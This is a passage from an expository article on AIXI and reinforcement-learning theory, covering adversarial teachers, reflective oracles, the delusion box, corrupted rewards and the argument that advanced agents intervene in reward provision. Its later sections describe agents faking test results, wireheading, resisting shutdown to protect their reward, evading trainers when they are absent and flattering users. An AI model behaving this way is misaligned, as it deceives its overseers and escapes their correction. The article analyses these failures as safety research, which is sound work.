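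If the changes are unpredictable, the dynamic oracle may be too demanding. Suppose the teacher tosses a fair coin before each cycle to decide whether A or B gives a reward of 1. Even AIμ, which has the true probabilities, can't predict the toss, so every agent earns an average of 1/2 per cycle. An oracle that always picks the rewarded action earns 1 per cycle, so every agent has an expected regret of $T/2$ relative to it. If we count the tosses as noise, both actions always have an expected reward of 1/2, and no agent has any regret.

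For agents with limited computing power, however, even a regular law may be too complex to learn. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that a larger environment simulates as part of itself. Such an agent always has less capacity than its environment and may be unable to represent the best fixed solution, so it has to keep revising an approximate one. The paper contrasts this with AIXI, which has no such constraint. It measures an agent's ability to keep adapting by how much continued learning improves its predictions, and gives no regret bound for changing rewards. A small agent may have to treat a teacher with a very long program as someone who keeps changing, even though for AIXI she is still one fixed environment.

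## A teacher who responds to the agent's program or policy

A teacher who changes her mind is still one fixed environment as long as her rewards depend only on the history. But someone who trains a computer program can usually also read its code, run a copy of it in advance, or measure how long it takes to answer. Hutter's model leaves out these possibilities because the agent's work tape is private and the environment receives only the agent's actions.

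AIXI's learning theorems also require that some program can compute the teacher's behavior, or at least its probabilities, so that she has a positive weight in the universal mixture. A teacher who knows the agent's program can violate either condition.

### A teacher who pays for the opposite action

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the teacher owns a copy of a deterministic program $P$. In each cycle, she runs $P$ on the history $h$ to find the action $P(h)$ that it would take next. She then pays for the other one:

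$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \neq P(h) \\ 0 & \text{if } a = P(h) \end{cases}$$

If the agent is $P$, it always takes the action the teacher predicted, so it earns 0 in a thousand cycles. A program that runs $P$ on the history and takes the opposite action earns 1,000.

This teacher violates neither condition, though she seems unfair to $P$. Her reward is a fixed function of the history and the action, and she is computable if $P$ is. She would still reward departures from $P$'s choices if the agent were some other program. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof for computable policies uses the same kind of environment.

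Now suppose the teacher reads the program of whichever agent she meets and rewards only the opposite of the action it chooses. With the same empty history, agent X starts with action 0 and agent Y with action 1. The teacher would give X a reward of 1 for action 1, but she gives Y a reward of 0 for it. No function of the history and the action can return both rewards, so she is not an environment in Hutter's sense. Every deterministic agent gets 0 reward from her, so she is also useless as a test of intelligence.

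If a single agent runs the same program $P$ all its life, a teacher who reads $P$'s code and a teacher who happens to have a copy of $P$ treat it in exactly the same way. Whether $P$ can learn about either teacher depends on whether its class of environments includes a teacher who can compute $P$.

### Why AIXI and AIXItl cannot model their own opponents

AIXI's class does not include such a teacher. To see why, suppose a program could compute the teacher who always rewards the opposite of AIXI's choice. Call this environment $\nu$ and its weight $w$. We also assume an infinite life with discounted rewards, and scale all values between 0 and 1.

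Every percept AIXI receives is consistent with $\nu$, so the weight of $\nu$ never falls below $w$. A policy that always reversed AIXI's choice would have a value of 1 in $\nu$, and therefore at least $w$ under the mixture. AIXI picks the policy with the highest value under the mixture, so it must always expect at least $w$ as well. But it earns 0 in $\nu$. Leike states that the expected value of an agent's own policy approaches the true value along its history, so AIXI's expectation would have to approach 0. This contradicts the lower bound of $w$, so no program computes this teacher.

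The argument works for any universal machine, including one with a dogmatic prior, so a computable teacher cannot withhold all reward from AIXI forever while continuing to offer it for the other action. If the teacher's program had 20 bits, $w$ would be about one millionth, which is still too large for her to do this. She can still set a trap, because after a trap no action earns anything and there is nothing left to learn.

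If a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, as Genewein and colleagues assume, then no human teacher can predict AIXI perfectly. AIXI's protection from prediction depends on its unlimited computing power.

AIXItl has no such protection, because a teacher with a large enough computer can run it and reward the opposite action. If programs are limited to $l$ bits, she needs about $2^l$ times as many steps per cycle as any of the programs AIXItl chooses among, so none of them can simulate her directly. A program that found a shortcut wouldn't help, because if AIXItl chose that program, its action would become AIXItl's, and the teacher would reward the other one.

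AIXItl therefore earns no reward, while a program that runs AIXItl and reverses its choice earns the maximum reward. That program needs slightly more time than AIXItl, so it exceeds the limit for competing programs. Hutter's theorem remains true because it concerns provable claims, not rewards.

A larger AIXItl might have enough time to simulate the teacher of the smaller one, but a teacher with a still larger computer could simulate the larger AIXItl. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard studies this kind of contest as a game between agents that try to predict each other. He shows that the game becomes an arms race in computing power for agents with enormous resources, and his software experiments suggest the same for agents with more modest resources.

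### Yudkowsky's copy challenge

In 2003, Yudkowsky told members of a mailing list on artificial general intelligence that humans could easily solve some physically possible problems that AIXI could not solve even in principle. He promised a challenge that would seem fair, measure success only by reward, and defeat AIXItl. Goertzel replied that he did not see this or believe it, but said he had not thought very hard about AIXI.

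Legg guessed that the challenge might involve Gödel statements, which are true but unprovable in a given formal system if the system is consistent. Yudkowsky rejected this idea, arguing that if a teacher punished AIXItl for wrong answers, AIXItl would infer from the pattern of rewards a better rule for recognizing such statements. He expected it to do far better than humans with the same limits on computation.

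His own challenge concerned a copy of the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player chooses, defecting earns one unit more. But two copies of the same deterministic program, given the same inputs, always make the same choice, so they get either 2 each or 1 each.

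Yudkowsky's reason for cooperating is known as superrationality, a term from Douglas Hofstadter. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should evaluate an action as if all sufficiently similar decision processes produced the same action. Another participant objected that game theorists do not generally accept this principle. Yudkowsky believed that AIXI could not take such correlations into account when choosing an action and would therefore defect against its own copy.

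The argument is less decisive than it looks, because in Hutter's model a percept may depend on the action just before it. A very short environment program can therefore make the other player repeat the agent's action in the same cycle. This mirror program misdescribes the mechanism, since the other player is a copy of the agent that makes its own decision, but it predicts every outcome correctly as long as both copies receive the same inputs.

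Suppose both copies have defected so far. Their histories fit the mirror program and also a program in which the other player always defects. The agent gives the mirror program a probability of $w$, and $n$ cycles remain. If the mirror program is right, cooperating from now on gains one unit per cycle. If it is wrong, a single attempt to cooperate loses one unit. The attempt is worthwhile if

$$n\,w > 1 - w.$$

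With 100 cycles left, $w$ only has to exceed about 1%. Both copies would make the attempt at the same time, get 2, and then keep cooperating. In a single game, the agent would need $w > 1/2$, so its choice would depend on the universal machine. The mirror program also takes almost no time to run, so even AIXItl's limited programs can count it towards their claims.

A harder challenge would give the copies different inputs, such as different roles in a negotiation. Their actions would no longer match, so a program that simply copies AIXItl's own action could not replace a full model of the other agent. AIXItl would then have to predict a program that takes far longer to run than any program it can use for the prediction.

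### Rewards that depend on the agent's code or heat

The Precommitment game is a more direct example of a reward that depends on the agent's program. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated world with two cells that lasts five steps. One robot, Rob, carries cargo worth \$1, and another, Omega, carries cargo worth \$100. Rob's score is the value of the cargo in its home cell at the end.

Omega will give up its cargo if Rob commits to giving up its own. Omega checks this by reading the first eight registers of Rob's memory, not by predicting Rob's behavior. The registers must contain a specific, very simple program that drops the cargo on the next step and does nothing else. A short program written for the game passes and gets the \$100.

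AIXItl never does, no matter how often it plays. It can write a command to its output register, but it can't replace the program that calculates the command. The large reward depends on the code in the robot's memory, which doesn't count as an action in Hutter's model, so two robots with different code could issue the same commands at every step and receive different rewards.

One commenter objected that a human can't turn her own brain into a fixed list of commands either, so we may learn little about intelligence from the game. Another pointed out that the successful program came from someone who already knew the rules, while an agent that could freely rewrite itself would probably break itself before it learned the rules.

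A third commenter proposed that AIXItl could win if Rob ran it inside a larger program that treats each output as a complete new program for the robot. The larger program would save a backup of AIXItl, run the new program, and then restore AIXItl. The contents of memory would then be part of the action, so AIXItl could learn what Omega wants. But a stricter Omega might also inspect the backup, which AIXItl would not control. So whether AIXItl fails depends partly on what its builders connect to its output.

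In a related game, Omega needs only a thermometer, because it defects whenever Rob's hardware gets hot. Rob can cooperate or exploit Omega, but working out how to exploit it takes a long computation that heats the hardware. An agent that cooperates without much computation gets 2, while AIXItl, which runs its enormous search in every cycle, gets 1 even if it always cooperates. A human teacher might respond similarly if she distrusted answers that took a long time.

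### The grain-of-truth problem

Human teachers and their students usually learn about each other at the same time. If the teacher and the agent predict each other, each needs a class of hypotheses that includes the other. This is the grain-of-truth condition, which the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied in 1993.

The condition is hard to meet because a Bayes-optimal agent has to plan against a mixture of all the environments in its class, which usually makes it harder to compute than the environments themselves. If the class contains only programs that run within a certain time, the agent takes longer than that to run. If the class contains all computable environments, the agent is AIXI, which is incomputable. Two interacting AIXIs are therefore outside each other's class, and the theorem that their predictions become accurate does not apply.

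Adding AIXI to the class as a hypothesis does not help. The larger class has a new mixture, and the best agent for that mixture is a new one that may also be missing from the class.

### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem in 2016 with a reflective oracle. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the same oracle.

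The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Random answers are necessary because a program could ask about itself with $p = 1/2$ and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The program would output 0 if the oracle always said "yes" and 1 if it always said "no", so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$, so a random answer is allowed.

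The same trick works for the teacher who rewards the opposite action. She queries the oracle on whether the agent will choose action 1 with a probability above 1/2. If the answer is "yes", she rewards action 0. Otherwise, she rewards action 1. The agent queries the oracle on which action has the higher expected reward.

If the answer to the teacher's question is "yes" with probability $q$, then action 0 has expected reward $q$ and action 1 has expected reward $1 - q$.

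- If $q$ were less than 1/2, action 1 would be better and the agent would always choose it. The oracle would then have to tell the teacher "yes" every time, so $q$ would be 1.
- If $q$ were greater than 1/2, the agent would always choose action 0. The oracle would have to answer "no" every time, so $q$ would be 0.
- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, both actions are equally good, and the oracle may answer the agent's question at random. The agent then chooses each action half the time, which allows the oracle to answer the teacher at random as well.

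Only the last case is consistent. The agent receives an average reward of 1/2 per cycle instead of 0, because the teacher can learn its probabilities but not the result of its random choice. If she could see that result before choosing the reward, the agent would receive 0 again.

Leike uses a reflective oracle to construct a large class of policies and environments that contains a grain of truth: an agent whose beliefs cover this class considers it possible to meet another such agent. The class is limit computable, which means that a program can approximate its members with guesses that eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have.

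Leike also proves that agents using Thompson sampling over the class converge to $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment with several agents. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. The theorem applies to a teacher only if she also learns in this way and pursues rewards of her own. An equilibrium also need not be good for anyone, as in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

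### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Hutter, extends AIXI further in this direction. It draws on reflective oracles and on 2025 work by Wyeth and co-workers that lets AIXI's environments contain other AIXI agents. Its agents also predict their own actions, using a single model of a "universe" that combines the agent's policy with its environment.

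If the agent's class includes the true universe, its predictions converge to the true probabilities even though the other agents keep learning. As in Hutter's theorem, this convergence requires neither stationarity nor the ability to recover from mistakes. Showing that the class includes the true universe is the difficult part. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that includes it, along with all computable universes.

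In this model, an agent can learn about others from its own choices. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of the same agent takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use them twice. A prior that favors short programs therefore strongly favors a universe with two copies before the agent has observed anything. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that under such a prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

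In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it expects a reward of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. This gives it a principled reason to cooperate, whereas the mirror program leads to cooperation only by accident. Philosophers call this approach evidential decision theory. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action causes, so it defects.

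The correlation does not always help. If a teacher perfectly predicts which of two actions the agent will take and rewards only the other, then taking either action is evidence that she has decided not to reward it. An agent that reasons evidentially therefore expects no reward from either.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs. But these beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Two agents might both defect because each believes that cooperating would be met with defection, and never find out otherwise. An embedded equilibrium instead requires a best response to the true similarities between agents, but the theorem does not guarantee that agents reach one.

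### Rewards for what the agent would have done

A teacher with access to the agent's policy can also test it on situations that never occur. Theorists call an environment extended if it receives the policy as well as the actions and can run the policy on any history. For example, a teacher who always watches the agent may want it to work when nobody is watching. In each cycle, she runs its policy on an imaginary history in which she has left the room. She gives a reward of 1 for work only if the policy also has the agent work in the imaginary history.

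One agent would always work, and another would work only while the teacher is watching. The teacher never leaves, so both take the same actions. She gives the first agent a reward of 1 per cycle and the second a reward of 0, because the second would stop working if she left, although its history contains no instance of this.

This undermines AIXI's method of picking the best action after each history separately. In an ordinary environment, that method produces the best overall policy because what the agent would do after one history cannot affect its rewards after an incompatible one. Here, working in the imaginary history earns a reward in the real one. If the agent were in an empty room, it would consider only the rewards still to come and might decide not to work, which would lose it reward in the room where she is watching.

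We could still average an agent's values over all extended environments, as the Legg–Hutter measure does for ordinary ones, but AIXI would no longer have the highest score by definition.

### Learning when the reward depends on the policy

An ordinary learning algorithm can fail even if the teacher looks only at the agent's current probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent does a thorough job instead of a quick one. The teacher reads $q$ from its program and pays $0.6q$ in every cycle, whichever job it does, plus 0.2 for a quick job. The agent's expected reward per cycle is

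$$V(q) = 0.6q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.4q.$$

The best policy is to be thorough every time, which earns 0.6. But at any fixed $q$, a quick job earns 0.2 more than a thorough one. An algorithm that compares the average rewards of the two actions and shifts towards the one with the higher average will reduce $q$ to 0, where it earns 0.2.

The mistake is to ignore how the reward changes with the policy. If $R_T$ and $R_Q$ are the expected rewards for thorough and quick jobs, the true effect of raising $q$ is

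$$V'(q) = \underbrace{R_T - R_Q}_{-0.2} + \underbrace{q R_T'(q) + (1-q)R_Q'(q)}_{0.6} = 0.4.$$

The algorithm accounts only for the first part. It can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all optimal given the rewards the policy itself brings about. Here the only ratifiable policy is to always do quick jobs, which is the worst policy.

AIXI would do better with this teacher. Unless two actions tie, it does not choose at random, so $q$ is always 0 or 1. A thorough job therefore always gets a reward of 0.6 and a quick one 0.2, just as if the teacher rewarded the jobs themselves. AIXI doesn't need to model the fact that she reads its program.

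A teacher's feedback can depend on the agent's policy even if she never reads its code. Many people praise a beginner for work they would take for granted from an expert. For example, a teacher might track the share $s$ of thorough jobs among the agent's previous ten, and give feedback of $1 - s$ for a thorough job and $-s$ for a quick one. A thorough job then gets 1 after ten quick jobs, but 0 after ten thorough ones, when a quick job would get $-1$.

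An algorithm can use this feedback to tell which way to change its behavior, but the feedback is a poor reward to add up. Agents that always do thorough work and agents that always do quick work both soon earn 0 per cycle. An agent that improves loses the gain if it later gets worse again, so the average reward over a long life approaches 0 for every policy.

If the teacher gives only praise and never punishes, the situation becomes worse. Hutter's model does not allow negative rewards, so she might simply replace them with 0. An agent that alternates between ten quick jobs and ten thorough ones then earns

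$$1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + \dots + 0.1 = 5.5$$

in every 20 cycles, or 0.275 per cycle, while consistently thorough work still earns almost nothing. This teacher is an ordinary environment in AIXI's class, because her feedback depends only on past actions. An AIXI that learned how she gives praise would do bad work on purpose so that she could praise it for improving.

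## An agent that can influence its teacher or its reward signal

AIXI's optimality theorems concern the reward the agent receives. If the agent can raise that reward by deceiving its teacher or tampering with the equipment that delivers it, the theorems may still hold, but they no longer imply that the agent does what the teacher wanted.

Hutter met this objection as early as April 2002, when he invited members of a mailing list to discuss his theory. Wei Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, replied that the model puts the agent's real goals into the environment, which has to evaluate the agent's decisions. He argued that unless the evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent can exploit the evaluator's weaknesses to collect rewards without accomplishing anything real, which he compared to drug abuse. He added that assuming a smart enough environment only moves the problem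 elsewhere without solving it.

Dai suggested building the evaluation into the agent. The agent's objectives would then have to cover the environment's internal state as well as what the agent perceives, because people care about things they will never see, such as events after their death. He expected this to be very difficult because there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs.

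*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender of the theory, applies a similar objection to safety training. Suppose trainers punish a robot controlled by AIXI whenever it approaches a cliff. AIXI learns what the trainers consider dangerous, and may predict that they will miss a sufficiently unusual danger. It may also notice that punishment comes only when their hands are near the button, and infer that it can approach the cliff unpunished when they are away. The critic expects AIXI to test this at the first opportunity, although a Bayes-optimal agent would do so only if it expected to gain from the test.

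### Intended and received reward

Let $r_k$ be the reward the agent receives in cycle $k$, and $u_k$ the reward the teacher would give if she knew all the relevant facts and nothing interfered with her judgement or the signal. In the true environment, a policy $p$ then has two values:

$$V^p = \mathbf{E}\sum_{k=1}^{m} r_k, \qquad U^p = \mathbf{E}\sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k$$

AIμ maximises $V$, while the teacher cares about the intended value $U$. If $U$ and $V$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, AIμ's $U$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best possible. This is because the policy with the highest $U$ has a $V$ at most $\varepsilon$ below its $U$. AIμ's $V$ is at least as high as that policy's $V$, and AIμ's $U$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below its own $V$.

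This guarantee requires the two values to be close for every policy, including policies nobody has tried. Suppose an agent writes software for 100 cycles. Honest work gets 0.8 per cycle in both intended and received reward, while faking the test results gets a received reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. Honest work would total 80 by both measures, but AIμ fakes the results and gets $V = 100$ and $U = 0$. A self-optimizing agent with a long enough life would also learn to fake the results in almost every cycle, while an agent too limited to discover how to fake them would serve the teacher better.

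A teacher who merely changes her mind creates no such gap, because the intended and received rewards change together.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies an agent that can rewrite its own percepts. The environment consists of an inner environment and a "delusion box", which sits between the inner environment and the agent and initially changes nothing. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action, and the box applies the program to that response before the agent receives it.

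Ring and Orseau consider four agents that plan like AIXI but have different objectives. They assume each agent has explored enough to consider the box sufficiently probable.

The reinforcement learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let $P$ be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the expected reward per cycle without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would receive the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

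$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is 2/3 if honest behavior earns 0.5 per cycle and about 91% if it earns 0.9. The agent may start earlier, because the calculation uses the most favorable assumption about leaving the box alone.

The goal-seeking agent receives a single reward when its observations indicate that it has reached a goal, and each cycle of delay halves the value of that reward. Suppose the box can produce convincing observations in 3 cycles, while actually reaching the goal takes 10. The reward from the box is then worth $2^7 = 128$ times as much, so the agent uses the box if it assigns a probability above 1/128 to the box working.

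The prediction-seeking agent earns a reward for each correct prediction, so it programs the box to output a sequence that is easy to predict. The agent makes fewer errors in discovering that the box exists than in learning how the whole environment works, so it can use the box before it can reliably predict the real observations.

The knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns very little from observations it has programmed, so Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently, at least if it already knows the true environment.

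The reinforcement learning agent only has to replace its reward, so it can still observe the world, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations and can no longer see it.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems. They expect learning agents to eventually behave like agents that know the environment, but Orseau's own disproof of AIXI's asymptotic optimality shows that this can fail. An AIXI that considers the box improbable might never try it. If AIXI does learn to use the box, its behavior is consistent with all of Hutter's theorems, because the inner environment and the box together form one computable environment, in which AIμ would use the box too. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

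Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to read and overwrite the agent's code. An agent that receives the maximum reward from the box has nothing more to gain, but it can lose the ability to operate it. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement for the agent is a program that makes the box output 0. The agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly as long as its own code survives, so it behaves like an agent whose only objective is survival. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for the goal-seeking agent to reach a safe state.

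They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It does what its designers built it to do, but its objective doesn't include any task a teacher might want done. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining the objective over the agent's model of the environment, so the objective depends on how accurate that model is.

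### Corrupted rewards

Rewards can also be wrong because of a faulty sensor or a mistake in the scoring. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat such errors and deliberate tampering as one problem. They start from a Markov decision process and give each state $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward the agent observes:

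$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The observed reward is then 1, although the true reward is low. In a real case from 2016, an agent in a boat racing game kept circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets. It got a high score but lost every race.

Everitt and colleagues measure regret in true reward, and prove that no agent can do well if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible. For each environment, they construct another in which a true reward of $x$ becomes $1-x$, and adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot distinguish the two environments, so if it earns a true reward of 90 in 100 steps in one, it earns 10 in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the worst-case regret of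 the worst policy. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

They then limit the number of corrupt states and make the environment easy, with no traps and many high-reward states. Even so, an agent that maximises observed reward, as AIXI does, can have almost the worst possible regret. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 per step in the long run.

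The same is true of a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. After visiting every state, this agent settles on the one that seems best. In another environment with the same observations, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt, and the agent cannot tell from its data which ones they are.

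Everitt and colleagues suggest having the agent optimise its reward less strongly. A quantilising agent picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and many states have high rewards, a suitable $\delta$ limits the agent's long-run regret to about 0.06 per step.

The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average rewards after a million cycles, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. Here it takes occasional random actions, while its softmax version more often chooses the actions it estimates to be better.

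| Agent | Observed, 1 goal tile | True, 1 goal tile | Observed, 4 goal tiles | True, 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

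Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, however many goal tiles there were. Quantilising depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones. The quantilising agents did much better with four goal tiles, but their true reward varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 0.3. With a single goal tile and the highest threshold, quantilising was hardly better than softmax.

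In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation to check a corrupt state's high reward against. Everitt and colleagues show that this problem can be removed if the agent can learn about one state while in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. If at most two states are corrupt, reports from five different states are enough to learn the true reward, because at least three of them are correct. More generally, the agent can learn all true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. It must also be able to reach every state.

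Under these conditions, the regret per step of the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward tends to zero. The same conditions would not help AIXI. If the kitchen reports reached AIXI as observations, it could learn that the shower is worthless to the robot's owner and still stand in it, because it maximises the reward it receives.

The theorem also assumes that the corruption in a given state never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can influence the corruption function. Persuading a teacher to misjudge future work is one example.

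### A theorem on optimising a wrong but fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a theorem about how much information an objective must contain to be safe. A designer has a true reward function $r^*$ over outcomes, such as whole sequences of future observations. Before the agent learns about the environment, the designer gives it an approximation $\hat r$. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected $\hat r$.

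Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. An agent without any knowledge, such as a robot with an untrained neural network, will probably fall over and do little harm. An agent that competently maximises an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its true value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these baselines.

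To reach the threshold, $\hat r$ must contain at least this much information about $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. The number $b$ is the average true value of maximising an arbitrary reward function, plus half its standard deviation. The last factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. The distributions here are for two coins that come up heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $b$.

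With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $b = 0.01$, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. The factor $1/p$ is so large because any single safe outcome the designer identifies will probably be unattainable, so the designer needs a very long list of them.

A few hundred megabytes would be easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that real tasks may require terabytes for a single outcome and involve millions or billions of outcomes, but these figures are illustrative, not measured. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. A second version lets outcomes within a group share the same reward but still assumes independence between groups.

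Limiting the agent's capabilities can help, as with quantilising. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even very little information about $r^*$ can be enough to define an objective that gives better results than acting with no information about $r^*$, provided the agent does not optimise that objective too strongly.

AIXI's objective is fixed too, but the theorem doesn't directly apply to an AIXI with a teacher, because it assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable. When a teacher is part of the environment, her preferences affect which reward sequences are attainable. She can also keep supplying information while the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating of the objective to help, but they leave to future work the conditions under which it averts catastrophe.

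### The argument that advanced agents will intervene in their reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a teacher's feedback is ambiguous in a way that more feedback cannot fix. If we give an agent a large reward whenever we like the state of the world, the agent may infer that our real aim was to deliver the reward, and nothing it observes can prove this belief wrong.

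Suppose a meter shows how clean a house is, and a camera sends the number on the meter to the agent as its reward. The reward might depend on how clean the house is or on the number the camera reads. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until somebody interferes with the camera. The agent can distinguish them by holding up to the camera a sheet of paper with a high number on it. If its reward rises, the agent has a reason to keep the paper there and stop anyone from removing it.

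The conclusion depends on several assumptions about the agent and its surroundings:

- The agent considers both hypotheses. AIXI does, because its mixture includes every computable environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account. AIXI does so by definition.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. For AIXI, this depends on the universal machine.
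- Testing the hypotheses costs little. The paper loses the agent at most a few rewards if the reward really depends on cleanliness. But if the agent expects its teacher to withhold all further reward after such an attempt, the test may not be worthwhile.
- The agent has enough possible actions for some intervention to succeed. A program that can only choose moves on a simulated chessboard may have none.
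- It can prevail against people who try to stop it. Unlimited computing power would help AIXI, but it would still have to learn about its opponents without falling into a trap.

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* disputes the assumption about possible actions in the case of simple systems with restricted actions, but notes that internet access could give an advanced AI many more actions. On the final assumption, it compares people's chances against such an AI to their chances of beating the program AlphaGo at Go.

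In a popular article for The Decoder, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. This conclusion is much stronger than the claim that an agent might cover a camera, and it requires an agent that gains from removing even small threats to its reward and has the power to do so.

### Trained systems need not pursue reward

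A more fundamental objection is that systems trained with reward may not pursue it. Alex Turner made this argument in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In common training methods, an algorithm uses reward to adjust a neural network's parameters. This strengthens the computations that led to rewarded actions, but it need not produce a network that represents reward or plans to obtain it. A network trained to find cheese in a maze might learn to seek cheese, or to go to the corner where the cheese usually was. *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, also discusses this objection and whether it is made convincing by an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction even though people pursue many other things.

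This objection does not apply to AIXI, because its formula adds up the predicted rewards for every course of action and selects the one with the highest total, rather than using reward to shape some other decision procedure. If AIXI predicts that covering the camera will yield the highest total, it covers the camera. AIXI can fail to tamper with its reward because it lacks the information to do so, because its prior assigns too much risk to the attempt, or because no intervention is possible, but not because it has some other goal.

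Evidence so far shows that training language models on human approval can reward the wrong behavior. Developers often fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then train the language model to score well on it, so an answer that people like can score well even if it is false. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and attributed the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Where automatic tests replace human judges, Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents that modified the tests to improve their results. These cases resemble Dai's exploited evaluator, but they do not show whether a model pursues approval itself or has only learned habits that happened to earn it.

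### An agent with short episodes and a sealed-off operator

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) states that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to intervene in its own reward. This requires AIXI to discover that such a plan is possible and worthwhile. The paper is a later version of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), which describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent designed to have no reason to seek power in the outside world.

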